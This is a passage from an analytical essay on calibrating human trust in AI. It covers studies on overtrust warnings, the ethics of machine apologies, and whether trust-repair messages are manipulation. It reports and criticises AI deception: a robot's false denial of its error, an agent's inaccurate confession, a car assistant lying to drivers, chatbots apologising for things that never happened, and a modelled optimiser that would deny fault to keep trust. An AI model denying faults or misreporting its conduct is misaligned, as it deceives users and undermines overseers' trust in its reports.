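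| Response | Trust level | Effect on reliance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Low | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | High | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |
| Ten-second pause before the final choice | High | Over-reliance fell | Rose |
| "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds | Low | No clear improvement | No improvement |

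The thinking message was false, because the simulated AI did no extra reasoning during the ten seconds. The researchers hoped the message would make people who undertrusted the AI take its advice more seriously. It didn't, but an explanation with some content did. The pause for highly trusting users came after the AI's answer and gave them time to think about it.

Always showing explanations worked less well than showing them only when trust was very low or very high. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to many misleading ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written a supporting explanation for every possible answer, right or wrong, so even a bad diagnosis came with a plausible argument.

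The adapted explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance fell. If the explanations had only made distrustful users more willing to switch to the advised answer, over-reliance would have risen by about as much as under-reliance fell. Part of the improvement may have come from a delay, since participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

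The method also worked with a real language model. Thirty graduates used Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, without adaptation, and thirty used a version that adapted to their trust. When trust was very high or very low, the adaptive version raised accuracy from 58.4 to 67.8 per cent. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent.

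These are the best results for dampening so far, but the rule behind them doesn't take the AI's reliability into account. It treats a trust score of 9 the same whether the AI is right 64 or 99 per cent of the time. With a nearly perfect AI, the rule would give users arguments against advice they were right to accept. It would also encourage users to listen to a terrible AI that they had sensibly stopped trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that later systems compare trust with reliability.

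In their own experiment, it is unclear which doctors trusted the AI too little. Working alone, the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the AI, so a doctor who thought it little help overall was roughly right. The mistake was rejecting the AI in the cases where it was right, so judging single cases better mattered more than having a higher or lower opinion of the AI in general.

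### When a lesson in failure backfires

De Visser and colleagues also suggest dampening trust by showing people what a system's failures look like. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried a similar approach with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews, then most of them did a "debugging" exercise on eight more, in which they corrected the AI's highlights, said whether its advice was right and learned the answer. Afterwards, participants judged another ten reviews. The researchers hoped that seeing how the AI fails would help people judge when to believe it.

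Among people who did the exercise, the share of correct decisions fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38 per cent of the time before the exercise and 30 per cent after it. They also became slightly worse at sticking to a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

One reason the exercise might have backfired is that the participants already trusted the AI too little, so most of them had no overtrust to correct. The AI was right on eight reviews in ten, but on average they guessed that it had been right on fewer than six, and the least accurate quarter of participants guessed fewer than five.

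The exercise also misrepresented the AI's accuracy. As He and colleagues explain in the published version, they deliberately made its advice wrong on half of the eight practice reviews, although it was wrong on only a fifth of the real ones. They wanted to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing its true accuracy. But anyone who took the practice reviews as a fair sample would have expected more than twice as many errors as the AI made. Training that shows people an AI's errors also needs to show how often they occur.

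The exercise may not have caused all of the decline. Some participants were given the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks without feedback, and the changes didn't differ significantly between the four groups. Still, there is no sign that debugging improved anyone's judgement.

A warning about one machine can also reduce people's trust in others. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified targets. In one condition, three drones were always right and the fourth was right 70 per cent of the time. People who knew which drone was faulty made more accurate decisions than people who didn't. But they also checked the three perfect drones more often than people who knew that all four were perfect. Combining performance feedback with training gave the best pattern of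 checking.

### Warnings that hardly change anything

The most recent attempt to build all of this into a working system is CRiDiT, a chatbot testbed that continually compares how trustworthy the machine is with how much the user trusts it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (*CRiDiT*, September 2026) tried it on 15 people doing hiring, financial and legal tasks, and recorded 144 interaction steps. When the user's trust score was too far above the machine's score, the screen showed a fixed warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." A hidden observer could also make the chatbot give a worse answer, correct an answer or add an explanation.

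The warning alone left the user's trust score unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where users seemed to trust the chatbot too much. Users also often missed the planted flaws, with no change in their scores afterwards in 16 of 25 cases.

Corrections narrowed the gap between the two scores in all six cases of overtrust. This result is partly built into the design, because the testbed counts a correction as evidence that the machine has become more trustworthy. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases. Additional explanations raised the user's trust in three of four cases without improving the machine's score, so they narrowed the gap only once. The system's rules had prescribed explanations for overtrust. Ding and colleagues attribute this mistake to designers inheriting their remedies from research on trust repair, which mostly deals with people who use machines too little.

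With so few people, and an observer who chose when to intervene, the experiment can't establish what works, but it does show how easily such a system can misjudge its users. CRiDiT based its starting estimate of the machine, 0.925 out of 1, on the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the testbed classed all 15 people as undertrusting the chatbot before they had used it. Its standard message for that state says that the system "performs well in general" and that users can rely on it, but a good score on a general knowledge test is poor grounds for telling a lawyer to trust the chatbot's work on a contract.

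The thresholds were also a problem. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for legal work, because errors there are costly, but the legal sessions triggered the fewest responses. Across all tasks, the system would have called for some kind of correction on 103 of the 144 steps.

### The price of caution

Frequent warnings soon lose their effect. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes how frequent, unspecific alerts in clinics can lead to alert fatigue and low trust. Staff then risk missing an important alert.

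Suppose an AI gets 95 out of 100 answers right, and each answer takes two minutes to check. If a warning makes the user check everything, they spend 200 minutes finding five errors, or 40 minutes per error. If the system instead flags 20 answers that include four of the errors, and the user checks only those, they spend 40 minutes, or ten per error, and miss one. Whether finding the fifth error is worth another 160 minutes depends on how much harm it would do. Checking everything may well be justified for drug doses, but not for the spelling of street names.

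A system that can distinguish its doubtful answers from its safe ones can warn people about only the doubtful ones. Without that ability, it has to warn them too often or not at all. But the people who most need protection are those using systems that can't detect their own errors.

The system also has to recognise overtrust. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI will often need to gauge and counter it. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants made this easy by reporting their trust after every problem, which few people would do at work. The researchers also tried to infer trust from each session's history, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their methods scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the moments it is looking for and raises few false alarms. A system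 that detects high trust must also judge whether that trust is warranted, since high trust in a very reliable system isn't overtrust.

Where detection is this poor, restricting what the machine does may be better than trying to change what the user thinks. Naderi and colleagues suggest that a robot that has made repeated errors should start asking for confirmation or switch to a safer procedure. OpenClaw's new rule to get Yue's approval first would do the same if the agent followed it. A confirmation step protects a user who trusts the machine too much, without anyone having to measure trust, as long as the user reads the plan before approving it.

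### Why a provider would lower trust

Liability can give a company a reason to discourage use of its product, even if it earns money from that use. Srinivasan and Thomason note that the maker of an AI assistant for doctors may worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, because it could be liable when a doctor follows bad advice. Aroyo and colleagues want researchers to study liability rules as a way to distribute the risks of overtrust.

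Liability can produce the wrong kind of warning, however. A permanent notice that the system can make mistakes would be true of any system, so it doesn't help users tell a good system from a bad one, or a safe answer from a doubtful one. If CRiDiT's users are typical, it hardly affects behaviour either. This suits the provider, because the notice barely reduces use and, after an accident, the provider can point out that the user had been told to check. A law that treated such notices as a full defence would reward companies for warning people in the least useful way.

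Customers who suffer the losses themselves have a stronger interest in effective dampening. An army that buys a drone, for example, loses soldiers if they trust it too much and gets no benefit from it if they trust it too little. This is probably part of why armed forces have paid for much of this research. The US Air Force and the Dutch Ministry of Defence supported the work on de Visser's theory, the Air Force helped fund the evacuation study, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund Srinivasan and Thomason's study.

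A provider may also lower trust early to keep it later. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes how workers often begin with high expectations of automation and lose trust when it disappoints them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing within its expected range. Modest claims at the start could prevent some of these losses. Kox's civilians forgave the drone that had expressed uncertainty more readily than the one that hadn't.

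This motive favours honest warnings only if somebody checks them. A provider that wants forgiveness can get it by attaching a modest level of certainty to every answer, whether or not that level is accurate. To catch this, a hospital or regulator could collect all the answers a system gave with 70 per cent certainty and check whether about 70 per cent were correct.

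## The objection that a machine cannot be sorry

An apology expresses regret and accepts blame. Because it predicts nothing, it can't be checked against a system's record the way a stated level of certainty can. Critics of machine remorse argue that current systems have no regret to express and can't take the blame. If so, a robot's apology is empty even when the robot is reliable and the user is right to keep using it.

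In the first days of 2026, a user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to apologise for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok's reply included "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025" and a statement that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". But nobody at xAI had posted it, and the company had been silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticises Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and others for running headlines in which Grok had "apologized" and was "fixing" its safeguards. Readers could easily have concluded that somebody had admitted fault and started repairs.

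### What a full apology requires

In *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, Kureha (2023) begins by distinguishing apologies from other ways of accounting for bad behaviour. People who apologise accept that they did the act, that it was wrong and that they are responsible for it. Someone who accepts the first two but not the responsibility is making an excuse ("I did it, but Mr. X told me to do so"). Insisting that the act was right is a justification, and claiming not to have done it is a denial. Many writers also expect an apology to involve regret, sympathy for the victim and a willingness to improve.

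The philosopher Nick Smith sets a higher standard, which he calls the categorical apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists its twelve features. The person apologising gets the facts right, is the one responsible, and doesn't apologise for a smaller wrong to avoid addressing a serious one. They regret the wrong unconditionally, tell the victim so, make amends and keep resisting the temptation to do it again. They also mean what they say and feel sorrow or guilt. Smith treats this as a benchmark, and most everyday apologies fall short of it. The rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message regretting the delay, is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues think little would be lost if the bank played music instead.

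Current systems can supply some parts of a full apology better than others.

**Admission.** A chatbot can describe a mistake fluently, but the description may be wrong. OpenClaw's confession to Summer Yue is one example. Some chatbots have even admitted to things that never happened. In AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, the writer opened new conversations and complained about advice ChatGPT had never given, such as to trade a cow for three beans, and ChatGPT apologised.

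A robot can cause harm, but Kureha finds wide agreement among philosophers that current robots can't be responsible for it. On the traditional account, responsibility requires control over one's behaviour and knowledge of what one is doing. Some philosophers add that blaming a robot is pointless because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Chatbots apologize without, as far as Magnus and colleagues can see, feeling any remorse. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, it replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part". The model had learned from people, who say such things about themselves.

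Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots lose all context when the user closes the window, so a resolution to change can't outlast the conversation. This is less true of an agent like OpenClaw, which can save a rule in its memory, though Magnus and colleagues would reply that a saved rule isn't a change of heart.

A robot can repair a mistake by fetching the right item after bringing the wrong one. It can also hand over a refund, but someone else has to pay for it.

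### The argument from agency

Falling short of Smith's benchmark shows only that chatbots can't make the weightiest apologies. Magnus and colleagues argue in three steps for the stronger conclusion that chatbots can't apologise at all.

Many philosophers think that a sincere statement requires a speaker who believes it and intends to communicate it, and that chatbots do neither. That would rule out apologies. But others argue that language models probably have states somewhat like beliefs, so Magnus and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a chatbot can make statements. They think it still couldn't apologise, for two reasons. First, an apology does something as well as describing something, and doing it requires the right standing. An umpire can put a player out by saying "out", but a spectator can't. Second, an apology expresses an attitude to oneself. If you hear someone say "I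 am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot's "I" comes from other people's first-person sentences, and in their view repeating these doesn't give it beliefs about itself.

The point about standing is the more convincing of the two, but it doesn't rule out every kind of machine apology. An airline's booking system can commit the airline by confirming a seat, even though the software has no beliefs about itself. In the same way, a company could authorise a chatbot to deliver an apology, and the apology would be the company's rather than the chatbot's.

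If users merely pretend that a chatbot's "I'm sorry" is sincere, they only add to a story about the chatbot and aren't led to any fact about the world. Other pretences can lead people to facts. If a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you can find the right stars without either of you believing in a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's answer about a museum's opening hours as if it were a person's testimony and arrive while the museum is open.

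Magnus and colleagues allow an exception for a system that apologises more profusely for graver mistakes and refuses to apologise when it has made none. Users could learn something about what had gone wrong from its apologies. A system that apologises for the three beans does not meet these conditions, but a better system might meet them without feeling anything.

The last step is moral. An apology can mend a relationship because the injured person, in accepting it, treats the offender as accountable and able to commit to doing better. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't take part in this exchange because they have no intentions or plans. They compare a chatbot to a person who says sorry whenever anyone complains, just to smooth things over. Such a person may be polite, but the apologies carry no weight. Smith allows that apologising to his dog might mean something to him, but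 that doesn't mean the dog could apologise to him.

Magnus and colleagues conclude that even an elaborate chatbot apology is at most a rote one. They know of no scholar who has defended the opposite view, so the disagreement is about whether the words do harm or good. They consider calling such apologies "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. An apology rests on a record of who did what to whom, and that record can be wrong even though the apology itself is neither true nor false. OpenClaw's apology can fail in this way whether or not the agent feels anything.

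This argument is strongest where a person has been wronged and wants someone to acknowledge it. It matters much less to a person deciding whether to use a machine again. If OpenClaw's new rule works, Yue could sensibly let the agent back into her inbox without accepting its apology. The improvements Magnus and colleagues want are also mostly about accuracy. They want chatbots to signal credibly that an error won't recur, to discourage reliance when they can't perform, and to stop apologising for correct answers.

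### Misdirected responsibility

Kureha is more concerned with the people behind the machine, and writes of a robot apology as shorthand for developers or operators making a robot apologise. The initial case against doing so is that an apology accepts responsibility, which a current robot can't bear. If users believe the apology, they will shift some of the blame from the people who built or ran the robot to the robot itself.

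Kureha expects several harms to follow. Developers who don't have to answer for a fault may not correct it. A child injured by a robot may trust it again because it promised to improve, even if nobody has improved it. In the long run, people may take human apologies less seriously if machines constantly apologize.

A reviewer suggested to Kureha that the robot could report each error to its developers as it apologised. Kureha replied that the listener still couldn't tell whether anyone had corrected the error. Yue is in the same position after the agent apologises.

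Kureha cites experiments in which people hold robots partly responsible for harm, though less than they would hold a person. In another study, Uchida and colleagues programmed the android Erica to say "I'm sorry" when it failed to recognise someone's speech. If the problem continued, Erica asked the person to speak more clearly. The researchers wanted the person to accept some of the blame too, so that the conversation would continue. Neither response mentioned the people who built the speech recognition.

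This shows that people blame robots and that designers can try to use this, but not that an apology makes people blame the company less. The Grok case gives some support to the claim that it does. The newsletter article *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that the headlines let the people who had made the decisions "completely off the hook". That goes too far, since Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world soon objected. Still, the headlines credited a machine with remorse while its maker had said nothing.

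One defence of robot apologies is that users treat them as fiction. People feel shy about undressing in front of a robot and hesitate to switch off one that begs for its life, yet when asked, they often say that robots have no feelings. They may be suspending disbelief, as a cinema audience does. On this account, someone who replies "that's all right" to Erica doesn't believe that Erica was at fault.

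Kureha doubts this because people seem to treat feeling and responsibility differently. Research on how people perceive minds found that they resisted the idea that robots have experiences but were more willing to credit robots with agency, which includes self-control and moral judgement. A user could therefore regard a robot's sorrow as fiction and still blame the robot. Kureha adds that even if both the sorrow and the responsibility were fiction, fiction can affect what people do. Robots may blur the line between fiction and reality more than films do, because people interact with robots and robots act in the real world.

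Kureha nevertheless finds some robot apologies acceptable. When Erica mishears someone, the person only has to repeat a sentence, and nobody behind the robot has done anything seriously wrong. Humans also apologise for things that aren't their fault. The Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologised after officials disqualified her over her suit at the Beijing Olympics, and some businesses hire out agents to apologise on a client's behalf. Kureha thinks it unfair to forbid robots from making such apologies when we tolerate them from people. Robots could also spare people some of the exhausting work of handling complaints.

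Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech in 2016 after malicious users encouraged it, is a contrasting case. Microsoft apologised, and Kureha thinks an apology from Tay itself would have been wrong because it would have obscured the company's serious failure. Between these extremes, Kureha would judge each case by how badly the people behind the robot have behaved, how far users believe the robot is to blame, and how much the apology affects users' behaviour. Young children need particular care because they may not distinguish fiction from reality.

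Designers may find this hard to apply because the same speech recogniser may be used for small talk, where mishearing a word is trivial, and for drug names, where it could be dangerous. A robot that says sorry whenever it mishears will therefore sometimes apologise for a serious failure that its makers should answer for. Kureha also questions the human customs behind the permission, and suggests building a robot that never apologises to make people think about how often they demand needless apologies.

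### What an apology can do without feeling

The best defence of machine apologies appeals to what an apology does, without claiming that machines are sorry. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews 85 works published between 2020 and 2023 and describes three functions of an apology. The affective function is to comfort the person harmed, the regulatory function is to show that the offender knows which standard they broke, and the informative function is to tell the other person what went wrong and what to expect next.

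They also divide an apology into twelve components, which they illustrate with a waiter, Taylor, who looks at a phone and spills coffee on a customer's book. The last column of the table lists what a machine would need to supply each component sincerely.

| Component | What Taylor does | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Says "sorry" | Only the word |
| Responsibility | Admits carelessness | A correct account of the fault, and someone who can answer for it |
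| Affirmation | Mentions the damaged book and interrupted reading | Knowledge of the harm |
| Explanation | Says the phone was a distraction | Access to the real cause |
| Moral admission | Calls this irresponsible | A grasp of the standard, and perhaps a commitment to it |
| Regret | Says "I feel truly awful" | A feeling |
| Reform | Undertakes to keep the phone away | A change that lasts |
| Repair | Offers to replace the book | The means, or an owner who pays |
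| Petition | Asks for forgiveness | A standing that makes forgiveness appropriate |
| Dialogue | Listens and responds | The ability to use what the person says |
| Engagement | Shows concern | Attention to the person's needs; real concern would also need feeling |
| Demonstration | Replaces the book and puts the phone away | Doing what it said it would do |

Regret requires a feeling, and so does engagement if the concern is to be real. Most of the other parts of an apology require knowledge or action. Harland and colleagues therefore say that a system must be able to work out what was its fault, explain the cause and adapt its behaviour. It must also detect the failure if nobody reports it. A robot that did all this would give its user good reasons to adjust their trust, even without saying sorry.

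Comforting people can be useful too, even though it gives no information about reliability. In an industrial experiment by Fratczak and colleagues that the review describes, a robot moved suddenly and collided with the person working beside it. People recovered faster when the robot apologised, and were less stressed by its later sudden movements. Calmer workers may do their jobs better. But the robot was still moving unexpectedly, so some of the alertness they lost may have been justified.

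The regulatory function is weaker in a machine. When a waiter says it was irresponsible to look at a phone, we take this as some evidence that the waiter will try not to do it again. But a language model can state a rule perfectly and then break it.

Harland and colleagues also found that researchers had not directly tested demonstration. Of the 85 works, 66 were experiments with people, and none isolated the effect of a system following through on its apology. A defence of apologies as information depends heavily on this missing evidence, though what makes a promise credible is a further question.

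Harland and colleagues disagree with Kureha about responsibility, although they wrongly present Kureha as holding that AI should never apologise. They argue that highly autonomous systems may create a "responsibility gap", in which neither the designer nor the user controlled what the system did, so there is no responsible human for an apology to conceal. Kureha had already argued that robots like Erica aren't autonomous enough to create such a gap, and that the organisation should accept responsibility where no individual is clearly to blame. That seems right even for more autonomous systems, because a company can compensate the victim and change the product even if it didn't foresee the error. The review itself describes a proposed "right to reparation", under which somebody must always answer for what an AI system does.

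### Whether "sorry" adds anything

The word "sorry" seems to increase trust even though it adds no information about the failure. Harland and colleagues found two studies that compared messages with and without it, such as "Sorry, an error occurred" and "An error occurred". In both, people reported more trust when the message included the apology, and in one they also behaved more trustingly.

Other comparisons are less clear. Two studies found no significant difference between a message containing "My apologies" and one containing "I am not responsible", but in others the apology did better. A robot that said "Oops, I think I made a mistake", without apologising, did better than one that stayed silent. Some participants in other studies disliked hearing a machine say sorry at all. Stronger expressions of regret also had mixed effects. A robot that covered its face with its hands did no better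 than one that used words. Harland and colleagues conclude that the distinct effect of "sorry" is unknown.

Even if the two positive results hold up, people may be responding to what "sorry" implies about fault. "An error occurred" leaves open whose error it was, whereas "sorry" suggests that it was the machine's. An experiment could separate this effect from that of the apology itself by comparing three messages: "An error occurred", "I made an error" and "Sorry, I made an error". A rise in trust from the first to the second would be a response to the admission, and a further rise from the second to the third would be a response to the apology.

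Whether that second rise was warranted would depend on when the system says sorry. The word is informative if a reliable or corrected system is more likely to say it than an unreliable or uncorrected one. That would be true if only systems that can detect their own errors said it unprompted, but not if every system said it after every complaint.

An honest apology can also lower trust, and sometimes it should. In an experiment the review describes, Rogers and colleagues had a car's voice assistant lie to drivers in an emergency, claiming to have detected police ahead so that they wouldn't speed. The apology that admitted the moral wrong restored trust least of the responses tested. Harland and colleagues point out that this apology also revealed the lie, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the admission from that of discovering the lie. Drivers who have just learned that their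 car lies to them have good reason to trust it less, but a designer who judged apologies by how much trust they restored would remove the confession.

### Seeing a mind in the robot

Apologies might also work better on people who think the robot really is sorry. Esterwood and Robert tested this online with 400 participants, using the same kind of warehouse task as their earlier experiment with 100 people. In four groups of 80, the robot made the same three errors as before, and after each one it apologised, promised to do better, denied the error or said nothing, depending on the group. In a fifth group it made no errors.

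Before the task, participants rated the robot on separate scales for conscious experience (the capacity for feelings such as joy, fear and pain) and intentional agency (the capacity to plan, reason and control oneself). The researchers then measured how much trust changed after each error and response.

Apologies and denials worked better on people who attributed more conscious experience to the robot. Promises showed no clear pattern of this kind. Perceived agency made no significant difference to how well any of the three messages worked. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who think a robot can feel are more likely to find it sincere.

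The robot denied its mistake by saying "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong", which the serial numbers showed was false. Yet the more feeling people saw in the robot, the better the denial protected their trust. This should worry anyone who hopes to improve apologies by making robots seem more alive, because whatever makes a robot's apology seem sincere may also make its false statements more persuasive.

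The experiment also strengthens the charge of deception. Users' false beliefs about a robot's feelings matter more if they affect trust, and here they seem to have done so. Everyone who heard an apology had worked with an equally reliable robot, so reliability can't be why the apology worked better for some than for others. Some participants may have been playing along with a fiction when they rated the robot's feelings, but in that case the fiction affected a real judgement, as Kureha warned it could.

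The researchers measured how much mind people saw in the robot but didn't try to change it, so people who saw more may have differed in other ways. A general tendency to forgive seems an unlikely explanation, since it should have made promises more effective too. But the difference between denials and promises fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment also didn't measure whom people blamed, so it bears on false remorse but not on misdirected responsibility.

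Esterwood and Robert note that designers could make a robot seem more conscious by giving it a friendly manner or describing it as capable of hunger and fear. They acknowledge that this may be deceptive and could lead people to trust a robot that can't do better. A friendly manner needn't mislead anyone, but telling users that a warehouse robot gets hungry is a lie, and it would raise trust for a reason unrelated to picking boxes. Whether such techniques also count as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

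### Who could apologise instead

The obvious alternative is for the company to apologize, since it can pay compensation, change the product and be taken to court. But a company has no feelings either. Its managers may or may not be ashamed, and the public usually can't tell. If people can reasonably accept a company's apology, missing feelings can't be the whole problem with a machine's. The more important difference is that people can hold the company to what it says.

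Some company apologies fall short. xAI apologised in July 2025 after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the team as writing that "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". The team blamed an update containing "deprecated code", which had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users of X, the social network. xAI had the standing to apologise, called the behaviour wrong and gave a cause that engineers could check. But the quoted explanation puts the fault in the code, even though somebody had to release it. Microsoft came closer to accepting responsibility over Tay, because it admitted that it hadn't tested the system properly against abuse.

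The official response to the images of children met fewer of the conditions. X's safety team offered no apology for what Grok could do, blamed the users who had prompted it and threatened to suspend their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM [child sexual abuse material]; no fixes announced* (2026). Both the users who ask for such images and the company whose product supplies them bear responsibility, so the response was, in Kureha's terms, an excuse.

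Grok's text was the better apology, judged by its wording alone. It dated the incident, described the harm, called it a breach of ethical standards and possibly of the law, and expressed regret. It also mentioned a review at xAI that the company hadn't announced. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) observes that chatbot apologies can look more like empathic or explanatory apologies than rote ones, because they pick up details of the context. These details make the apology more convincing without committing anyone to anything.

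A company could keep the useful parts of an apology without having its system pretend to be sorry. After a failure, the system could state what went wrong as far as it can tell, what has changed, and who is responsible for the rest. If an apology is due, a named person or team could write it and the system could pass it on, with a way for the user to reply.

Responsibility is harder to assign for an open-source agent like OpenClaw. Yue chose to connect it to her inbox, other people wrote its software, and a language model generated its replies. But the maintainers are better placed than the agent to apologise for compaction, because they can check whether it still drops instructions and change it for every user.

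## The objection that trust repair is manipulation

People who see trust repair as manipulation worry that users may return because a company has found persuasive wording, rather than because they have learned something about the machine. Even a company that apologises in its own name and accepts the blame may have chosen its words because a test showed that fewer customers cancelled after reading them. Critics can raise this objection while granting that the machine deserves another chance.

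Whether trust repair is manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) reviews many attempts to describe the influence that falls between the two. Three of them lead to different conclusions about ordinary repair messages.

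### Four messages after one mistake

Suppose a warehouse robot loads the wrong box because a smudge on its camera made it misread the serial number. It could respond in four ways:

- It plays a scripted apology, "I'm sorry I got the wrong box", as it does after every error.
- It gives a true explanation: the camera is smudged, so it misread the label.
- It makes an excuse by remarking that the last shift left the shelf untidy. That is true, but it didn't cause the error.
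- It issues a false denial: "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong".

The apology and the denial come from an experiment in which 164 people worked with such a robot. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes the experiment.

Many people describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers only methods that work without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. It excludes all four messages, because the worker hears each one and can think about it. It excludes even the denial, because a worker who believes that false statement still reasons well from it. It also excludes nagging and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative.

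Philosophers have therefore adopted looser definitions of manipulation. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". By this definition, the denial and the excuse are manipulative, and the scripted apology may be. The robot plays the same apology whether or not anyone has cleaned the camera, so the apology's effect doesn't depend on whether the worker should trust the robot again. The explanation is not manipulative, because a worker who hears it can check the lens.

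Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. The denial deceives outright and the excuse deceives by implication. The apology is harder to classify. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises the usual theory that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing. Readiness to forgive is hardly a weakness among people, since somebody who sincerely regrets a mistake will often take more care. A recorded apology gives no such assurance, so a designer can exploit the listener's readiness to forgive. How far depends on the listener, since an experienced worker may treat "I'm sorry" as a kind of error beep, while a child may think the robot is sad.

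Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how they decide, and the target isn't, and couldn't easily become, aware of it. Planting a false belief is one way to do this. A scripted apology can also be a hidden influence, even though everyone knows that apologies are meant to placate, because the worker can't see why the robot used those words at that moment. For example, the manufacturer may have tried twenty wordings and kept the one that stopped people from checking the boxes.

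| Message | Fails to track reasons | Deceives or plays on a weakness | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted apology | Yes, if it is the same whether or not the fault remains | Depends on the listener | Only if the reason for using it is hidden |
| True explanation | No | No | No |
| Blame-shifting excuse | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| False denial | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the worker checks the serial number |

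The accounts disagree most about the apology, which is also the repair that researchers have studied most. Each also has problems with other cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence seems to leave out peer pressure and nagging, because the target usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that people who use these tactics are trying to manipulate and failing to hide it. If every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then so does dressing smartly for a job interview, and a polite apology may be no worse than that.

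On Michael Klenk's account, people manipulate when they don't care whether their method reveals good reasons to the other person, so even giving the true explanation could be manipulative. Suppose the manufacturer tests the smudge explanation against the untidy-shelf excuse and keeps the smudge explanation, which is true, only because it retains one per cent more customers. The worker then gets accurate information by luck. It seems better to call the manufacturer's policy manipulative than to call the message manipulative, because the worker can still use the explanation to decide when to rely on the robot.

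### What the provider gains

The commercial version of the objection is that repair messages can easily become dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices that serve the provider and that users would not otherwise make. A subscription company earns the same from a user who stays whether or not it has fixed the fault that nearly drove them away, and writing a new sentence takes far less work than a fix that may occupy engineers for months.

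Suppose 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month run into the same fault. The company shows each half a different message, and 90 per cent of one half stay, compared with 92 per cent of the other. Sending the better message to everyone would keep 2,000 more subscribers than sending the worse one, which is worth $40,000 a month. With groups that large, chance would almost never produce a two-point gap, but with 100 people in each group, a size more typical of academic experiments, it easily could. Esterwood calls the average effect of repair too small to matter in practice, but a company with millions of users might still find it worth pursuing.

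This kind of testing also makes the message uninformative, because the company will send the best-performing wording to everyone, including users for whom the fault has not been fixed.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* suggests how optimising for trust could lead a robot to deceive people. The researchers modelled people's trust as either high or low and estimated how likely it was to change after each event. When a delivery failed and trust was high, it stayed high with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied fault, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation and 0.74 if it gave a long one. When trust was low, a long explanation raised it with a probability of 0.10, and an apology with a promise did so with a probability of 0.04. A system built only to maximise trust would therefore deny fault to people who still trusted it, even when it was to blame, and explain itself to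 those who didn't. The researchers advise against denial where it deceives people or shifts blame from a robot that is at fault, but an automatic optimiser would avoid it only if someone built in that constraint. Completing the next delivery, the only one of these repairs that requires the robot to work, raised low trust with a probability of 0.21, about twice that of the best message.

No one at the company has to intend any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out different interface elements and keeps whatever increases engagement. Some philosophers would say the algorithm can't manipulate because it has no intentions, and others would say it manipulates in a looser sense. A more practical answer is to hold designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative results. A company then couldn't avoid blame by leaving the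 wording to a test.

### Apologies and students who came back

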